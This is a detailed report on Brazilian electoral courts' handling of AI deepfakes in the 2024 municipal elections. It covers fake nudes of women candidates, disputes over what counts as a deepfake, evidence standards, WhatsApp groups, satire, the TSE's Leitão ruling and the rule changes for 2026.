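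The Supreme Court struck down part of the court-order rule in 2025, and Congress had not replaced it when President Lula's government signed *Decreto nº 12.976* in May 2026. The *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026*, from CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, describes this gap. The decree expressly covers nudity created by montage or AI. After a victim's notice, a platform has two hours to deal with unauthorised intimate content, six hours for other plainly illegal content against women and 24 hours for the remaining cases, according to the law firm TozziniFreire. The platform must either remove the material or explain why it is keeping it and how to contest that decision. The decree took effect on 20 July 2026 under the supervision of the data protection agency, according to another law firm, BMA.

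This would have given Arsenio a stronger claim against any site within reach of Brazilian law. It would probably have helped Rosim less, because her picture was shared on WhatsApp. Private messages are exempt from the new duty of care, as TozziniFreire's *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers’ obligations* notes.

### No rulings from the regional courts

Caballero and colleagues searched regional electoral court rulings on deepfakes up to 19 September 2024 and found none on fake nudes. That was 12 days after the X post about Amaral, so an appeal was unlikely to have been decided by then. Azevedo's later search is better evidence because the 101 rulings she found run at least to June 2025, and they include none of the sexual cases she found in the press.

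The regional courts therefore never settled whether a fake nude of a candidate is an electoral matter. In other deepfake cases, judges first asked whether the message had political or electoral content and, if it had none, treated it as outside their jurisdiction. A judge could have treated a fake nude with no caption the same way and left it to the ordinary courts. Arsenio's case would have been much harder to exclude on that ground, because the material carried her campaign number.

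Caballero and colleagues suggest several reasons for the silence: slow investigations, difficulty in getting a case before the electoral courts, the harm a complaint can do to the victim's life and campaign, and fear of provoking more abuse. Getting a case before the courts is difficult because a complaint about irregular propaganda must include proof of who made it, or that the candidate who benefited knew about it beforehand. In a Paraná case about a non-sexual deepfake, the regional court rejected screenshots of a WhatsApp group as too weak to prove who had shared it. A woman with a picture forwarded by strangers would usually have even less evidence.

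Azevedo also blames judges for not applying a 2023 protocol on taking gender into account in their decisions. That may explain bad rulings, but it could explain the absence of rulings only indirectly, if women expected to be treated badly and so did not go to court.

### How many of the victims were women?

Azevedo found 61 deepfake rulings with male victims, 11 with female victims and four with both. Another 23 had no direct victim, one was sealed and one was missing from the court's system. The table compares her figures with women's share of the candidates and with a count of political violence compiled by researchers at Unirio, a federal university in Rio de Janeiro.

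| Group | Women | Total | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings with victims of one sex (Azevedo) | 11 | 72 | 15% |
| The same, plus rulings with victims of both sexes | 15 | 76 | 20% |
| Candidates for all offices | 158,989 | 463,324 | 34% |
| Candidates for mayor, state capitals only | 36 | 171 | 21% |
| Victims of political violence, January to 16 September (Unirio) | 126 | 455 | 28% |

Women were victims in 11 of the 72 court rulings. If the lawsuits had the same mix of offices as DFRLab's cases, the expected number would be about 13, a difference too small to support any conclusion. Of DFRLab's 78 cases, 65 concerned races for mayor, and women were only about 15% of mayoral candidates nationwide. Women look underrepresented among the victims when compared with their share of all candidates, but that comparison is less suitable because most candidates run for the council.

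Even this comparison covers only disputes that reached a regional court, and fake nudes were unlikely to get there. Only six of the 101 rulings involved an anonymous offender, whereas fake nudes are normally anonymous. Azevedo's data also excludes police reports and criminal investigations. Adding the five women from the press to her total would be unfair, since many fakes of men never reached a regional court either. The content does differ by sex. All five candidates in DFRLab's pornographic category were women. A man could also face a sexual fake, but the disputed video that supposedly showed the mayor of Vitória do Xingu with a teenager was meant to accuse him of a crime.

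Caballero and colleagues exaggerate when they write that none of the men in the São Paulo race had his image altered. Their own note discusses a video that put Ricardo Nunes's face on Ken, Barbie's boyfriend. A regional court found the video too obviously comic to deceive anyone.

### The wider abuse

Fake nudes were a small and new part of a violent campaign. Unirio's observatory had recorded 15 killings by mid-September. On 22 September, after its count closed, somebody fired four shots into a car carrying Thaís Margarido, a candidate for mayor of Guarujá, with an aide and two children, but nobody was hurt. Beatriz Carvalho, a political scientist in the Unirio group, said the group would include deepfakes of women in later surveys, so its count of 126 women cannot be used to work out how common fake nudes were. She also warned that women's lower share of recorded violence could reflect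 underreporting, partly because victims do not always recognise what happened to them as violence.

Much of the sexist abuse did not require AI. In May the mayor of São Caetano do Sul called Bruna Biondi, who was running for the council, a "tchutchuca", slang for a docile and sexually available woman. She reported him to electoral prosecutors for gender-based political violence, and did not have to prove who had said it. In Porto Alegre, a forged screenshot of a tweet made the mayoral candidate Maria do Rosário appear to defend rapists. Azevedo lists it among deepfakes of women, although it is an ordinary forgery rather than a deepfake.

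### Harm to the women, and to their vote

The best direct evidence of harm is that three of the women spent part of a short campaign reporting sexual images of themselves to the police or a court. Amaral said that opponents had already tried to discredit her over her age and height, and that it was unacceptable for both women in the race to face such attacks. Publishing the images harmed the women whether or not anyone believed they were real.

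Nobody appears to have measured the longer-term effects on the 2024 candidates or on women who decided not to stand, but more general sources describe plausible ones. Correio da Manhã lists anxiety, shame, depression and social isolation among the possible consequences for victims of malicious deepfakes. The Ministry of Women warns in a guide on gov.br that digital violence can drive women out of public life, and Carvalho fears that it also deters women who have not yet run. Prosecutors in Brasília included advice on reporting gender-based political violence in their guidance for the 2026 election, according to Jornal de Brasília's *MPDFT alerta para uso de deepfakes nas eleições* (2026).

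There is no comparable evidence of lost votes. Amaral came fourth in São Paulo with just under 10% of the vote, Helena won less than 2%, and Rosim won a second term in Bauru, but it is unknown how any of them would have done without the images. Some voters may have thought less of them, while others may have sympathised.

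## 2024 to 2026: removal orders, fines and the dispute over what counts as a deepfake

People who complained to the electoral courts about a deepfake usually wanted it taken down first and those responsible punished later. A candidate, party, coalition or prosecutor brought the case to the local electoral judge, with links to the posts and any proof of who had made them. The judge could issue an urgent removal order before hearing the other side, then decide whether to confirm it and add a fine. The losing side could appeal, but the TSE would consider only points of law.

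### Two weeks in Coração de Maria

Odilon dos Santos Silva, in *Desafios da Justiça Eleitoral na responsabilização por propaganda eleitoral manipulada*, followed one such case in a town in Bahia with just over 18,000 voters. Three anonymous Instagram profiles had posted what he describes as AI-made images and false, sensational claims about six council candidates. Their party, the PSD, filed a complaint on 29 August 2024 against the profiles and the Brazilian arm of Facebook, Instagram's sister company. On 12 September the judge ordered the removal of the posts and told Instagram to hand over the account holders' details. The order was only partly obeyed, and the court ran out of time to establish who was responsible. The ruling became final on 16 October, ten days after the vote.

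Fourteen days is quick for a court, but it is a long time in a campaign of about seven weeks. Silva thinks the posts may have lost the party seats, since four of its candidates were already councillors and only one was re-elected. This is possible, because a candidate there can win a seat with 500 votes or fewer, but he accepts that many other things decide an election.

It is unclear how typical the delay was, because Azevedo recorded when each appeal ruling came out but not when the complaint was filed. A 2022 TSE rule sets a two-hour deadline for removals, as Leite and Azeredo note, but it concerns false claims about the electoral process, not attacks on a council candidate. Many complainants got no removal order. Silva cites a September 2024 count by the legal news site JOTA, which found that only four of 18 cases judged by regional courts had led to one.

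In Gravataí, judges disagreed about whether a picture of two would-be candidates as clowns was a deepfake. One ordered its removal, and another then called it a crude montage. On 6 September the regional court of Rio Grande do Sul agreed with the second judge. According to Caballero and colleagues, it held that a rough montage made without AI or any sophisticated technique is not a deepfake. The court could have reached the same result more simply, because the TSE's flat ban covers only audio and video, and this was a still picture.

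### Counting the rulings

Three studies looked at how the regional courts handled such disputes. Caballero and colleagues searched rulings up to 19 September 2024 for "deepfake" and its variants. They found 57 rulings and examined all but one, which was sealed. In 51 of the 56, the material dated from before the official campaign, which is unsurprising because the campaign had only recently begun. In 14, the court held that the content was not electoral.

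Before the campaign began on 16 August, people could praise or criticise a would-be candidate as long as they did not explicitly ask others to vote, or not to vote, for someone. Some judges therefore looked for such a request before they considered the fake. The São Paulo court did this with the video of Ricardo Nunes as Barbie's boyfriend, and held that the deepfake ban did not apply without a request. The Minas Gerais court reasoned that whatever is forbidden during the campaign is also forbidden before it. The Minas Gerais court's reasoning is more convincing, because Article 3-A of the campaign rules also penalises early electoral content that uses a method banned during the campaign.

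Azevedo later ran a similar search with no cut-off date. It returned 137 appeal rulings, of which she discarded 36 as irrelevant. Judges treated the content as a deepfake in 41 of the remaining 101 rulings and did not in the other 60. She classified 49 of those 60 by reason. Lack of proof was the most common reason the judges gave, in seven rulings, followed by the absence of AI, in four. In another eight, the judges did not address the question.

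Of the 101 complaints, 60 failed, but this does not show that all 60 were false alarms. Some probably involved fakes that nobody could prove, and at least one failed because the appeal was late. Cases that are appealed also tend to be the ones open to dispute.

Leite and Azeredo searched more broadly, for "artificial intelligence" in regional rulings from March to December 2024. They found 310 rulings, many of which did not discuss the new rules, and analysed a small selection in depth. Their study is therefore more useful for understanding the judges' reasoning than for statistics.

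### Does a deepfake have to be capable of harm?

A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia, in Minas Gerais, posted a video that showed his dead grandfather, a former mayor, hugging him. The video marked the grandfather's birthday and was labeled as AI-generated. The Minas Gerais court still ordered its immediate removal under threat of a fine. The judge accepted that the video might not have misled anyone or affected the race, but said the ban on deepfakes was total.

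Other courts looked for some sign of harm. In Belo Campo, Bahia, a fake video used the face and voice of the television presenter Renata Vasconcellos to promote a candidate. It was posted once, on a profile said to have 30,000 followers. The regional court agreed that the video was a deepfake but imposed no penalty. It accepted the prosecutors' view that the video was fanciful and humorous, and that nobody had proved it influenced a significant number of undecided voters.

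The São Paulo court reached the opposite conclusion about a video in which the news anchor William Bonner seemed to promote a candidate. The candidate had shared the video himself, so there was no victim to complain, and prosecutors brought the case. The court held that the rule protects voters from manipulated content that could influence their choice, whether or not it is sophisticated. Courts in Paraíba and Mato Grosso also penalised fake endorsements by Bonner and the sports commentator Galvão Bueno, according to Azevedo.

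Part of the difference arises because Belo Campo was an abuse-of-power case, while the São Paulo complaint concerned irregular propaganda. The February 2024 resolution sets no threshold of seriousness for abuse of power, so the Bahia judges in effect added one. They had a good reason, since a single silly video would otherwise be enough to overturn a town's vote. But their standard of proof was close to impossible to meet, because the ballot is secret and nobody could have shown how many undecided voters a video had swayed.

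Courts are similarly split over whether the quality of a fake matters. The Gravataí approach allows crude fakes because they fool nobody. In Santa Luzia, Maranhão, an Instagram video used AI-generated audio to make local politicians appear to confess to belonging to a corrupt gang. The regional court conceded that lawyers might find the editing crude, but pointed out that the audience was a town of about 45,000 voters with every level of education. It found that the video could cause harm and ruled against it, Leite and Azeredo report. This seems sensible, because judges who have closely compared a clip with the original are poorly placed to say what a voter would notice on a phone.

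Ordinary edits could also be illegal. In Pranchita, Paraná, a party added its candidates' pictures and logos to photographs of an Independence Day parade and posted them, so that teachers and others there seemed to support the candidates. The court ruled that this breached the general ban on decontextualised content that could unbalance the contest.

### How private is a WhatsApp group?

In Paraná, someone shared a deepfake in which a woman candidate appeared to admit that she feared a rival. The local judge imposed a R$10,000 fine, but the regional court lifted it because the video had appeared in a WhatsApp group of 67 people and there was no evidence that it had spread. The court kept a separate R$2,824 fine because the defendant had misrepresented the facts and withheld information about the group's administrators.

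The judges were applying an older TSE principle that messages in private groups are not normally campaign propaganda unless they go viral. Caballero and colleagues found that the potential to go viral came up in 21 of their cases. The threshold varied, as these rulings from the three studies show.

| Place | Audience in the case | Outcome on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A municipality in Paraná | One group of 67, or 2.79% of local voters | Deepfake, but no propaganda fine |
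| Rio Verde, Goiás | One group of 108, in a city of over 150,000 voters | No illegal early campaigning |
| Serra Talhada, Pernambuco | Several groups with 308 members in total | Illegal early campaigning |
| A municipality in Maranhão | One open group of more than 700 | Illegal early campaigning |

The Paraná court described 2.79% as "only" a small part of the electorate. The same share of São Paulo's electorate would be about a quarter of a million people.

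One argument for leaving private groups alone is that people talk politics with friends and relatives there, and a court should not treat every forwarded clip as a campaign advertisement. But WhatsApp was the main channel for the deepfakes that DFRLab recorded, and a candidate can seldom prove that a clip has spread there, because only the members of each group can see it. The Pernambuco court partly addressed this problem in a case from Ipojuca, where two citizens had circulated videos accusing a councillor and the mayor of crimes. It accepted WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, together with the number of groups and the gravity of the content, as enough evidence. The local judge had fined the two men R$20,000, so citizens as well as candidates risked fines.

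### When the fake is a joke

Another video, which circulated on WhatsApp in Icatu, Maranhão, before the campaign, also featured Bonner's voice. It imitated a newsflash from his programme, announcing that the town's councillors had finally been found after being missing for more than three years. The video displeased the councillors and the mayor.

The regional court accepted that the video used a deepfake but found no illegal early campaigning. It treated the video as acid political criticism, protected by freedom of expression, and found no request to vote against anyone and no false statement of fact. Viewers were unlikely to think the councillors had literally been missing. Mimics have long imitated politicians and presenters saying things they never said, and it would be odd to make the same joke illegal because software produced the voice.

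However, the resolution contains no exception for satire. The practical objection to adding one is that anyone who makes a malicious fake can claim afterwards that it was a joke, and that forwarded clips often lose the context that made a joke obvious. The Icatu video was an easy case because its claim was absurd, but a deepfake of Bonner announcing that the mayor was under investigation would be much harder to excuse.

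### Who has to prove it?

In Pará, the regional court considered a complaint about a video with the voice of a sitting mayor. It held that it could not treat the video as manipulated without technical evidence, unless the manipulation was crude enough to see. A court in Minas Gerais went further and wanted an expert examination even though the video combined part of *Save Ralph*, an animated short film about animal testing, with pictures of and references to a candidate.

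Azevedo objects that the resolution does not require expert evidence. The Pernambuco court used none in the Ipojuca case, where the judge could hear that someone had laid speech over the pictures. In another Pernambuco case, a video appeared to show a would-be mayor being booed in the state assembly. The court compared it with the original and called it a deepfake. The comparison proved that someone had altered the footage, but it could not prove that they had used AI.

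These shortcuts work only for poor fakes or fakes made from a known original, so they don't help against a good cloned voice saying something new. Taken together, the Pará and Gravataí rulings mean that a candidate can challenge a crude fake without an expert, but it may not count as a deepfake. A convincing fake does count, but the candidate needs an expert to prove it is fake, probably before the campaign is over.

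Even so, some caution is justified, because politicians can call genuine recordings deepfakes and experts may disagree, as they did in Fortaleza. A judge could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an urgent, reversible removal order than for a fine, and should want much stronger evidence before stripping someone of office. The regional rulings do not draw this distinction consistently.

### The TSE's ruling against Evandro Leitão

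The TSE answered one of these questions when it ruled on the TikTok video in which celebrities, including Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo, seemed to endorse Leitão for mayor of Fortaleza. A local judge fined Leitão R$15,000, half the legal maximum. The regional court of Ceará overturned the fine, and a single TSE judge, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, reinstated it.

Leitão appealed to the full court. The TSE (2026) unanimously rejected the appeal on 8 May 2026, more than 18 months after the election. The court reasoned that the deepfake ban is "objective", meaning that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, without proof that the content could mislead voters.

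This is the strict reading of the resolution, and the case was a clear test of it. Few people in Fortaleza are likely to have believed that Tom Cruise had an opinion on the mayoral race, so Leitão should have won the case if potential deception mattered.

The drawback of this reading is that it treats an absurd celebrity video or a labelled birthday tribute as the same kind of offence as a forged confession. Judges can vary the fine, but only within the legal limits. The advantage is that they no longer have to guess how a clip affected voters, which they did badly and had little time to do. Candidates also know what is allowed, at least for videos they post themselves.

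The ruling does less to settle the other disagreements. Leitão's video was on a public TikTok profile, so the court did not have to decide how many members a WhatsApp group needs to count as public. The video was also plainly electoral, unlike the material in the 14 cases that Caballero and colleagues found. The "objective" test weakens the argument that a joke is harmless, but a court could still hold that a satirical video by an ordinary citizen does not serve to help or hurt a candidacy.

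The judgment also left the rules of evidence unchanged. The TSE explained that it had given the regional court's findings a different legal classification without re-examining the facts, which its precedents forbid at that stage. The judgment would therefore be of little help to a complainant who lost in the regional court because nobody could prove the manipulation.

### The threat of losing office

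When the TSE's leaders announced the rules, they emphasised that candidates could lose their registration or office for breaking them. Among the rulings Leite and Azeredo discuss, the closest to that penalty came in a case against a council candidate in Minas Gerais, over a video on her social media that supposedly contained an AI-manipulated voice. The local judge barred her from standing for eight years and fined her R$50,000, partly for repeatedly disobeying court orders. She would also have lost her seat if she had later entered the council as a substitute. The regional court annulled the judgment because no expert had examined the audio.

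The other abuse-of-power case, in Belo Campo, also ended without a penalty on appeal. The two cases suggest that appeal judges were reluctant to apply the resolution's harshest provision as written, even when they had no doubt that a video was fake. But two cases are too few to establish that no one in Brazil lost office over a 2024 deepfake. The Leitão judgment concerned only a fine, so it does not settle whether the judges were right.

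### What changed for 2026

For the general election of October 2026, the TSE added a blackout on AI-generated campaign content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Deepfakes and unlabelled AI content were already illegal, so the blackout mainly affects labelled material that would otherwise be allowed.

The blackout's timing makes sense after 2024. An order that takes 14 days to obtain, as in Coração de Maria, comes too late for a clip that appears on the Friday before a Sunday vote. A blackout also makes decisions simpler for platforms and judges, who need not consider whether a label is prominent enough. They still have to recognise AI content, though, and a blackout will not deter someone already willing to circulate an illegal fake anonymously on WhatsApp.

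The TSE also used urgent orders in 2026. In *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, the judges upheld one that partly granted the Liberal Party's request to remove a video that federal deputy Lindbergh Farias had posted on social media. The complaint alleged early negative campaigning, and the video apparently used AI without a clear label. The order was provisional and did not decide whether Farias should be punished.
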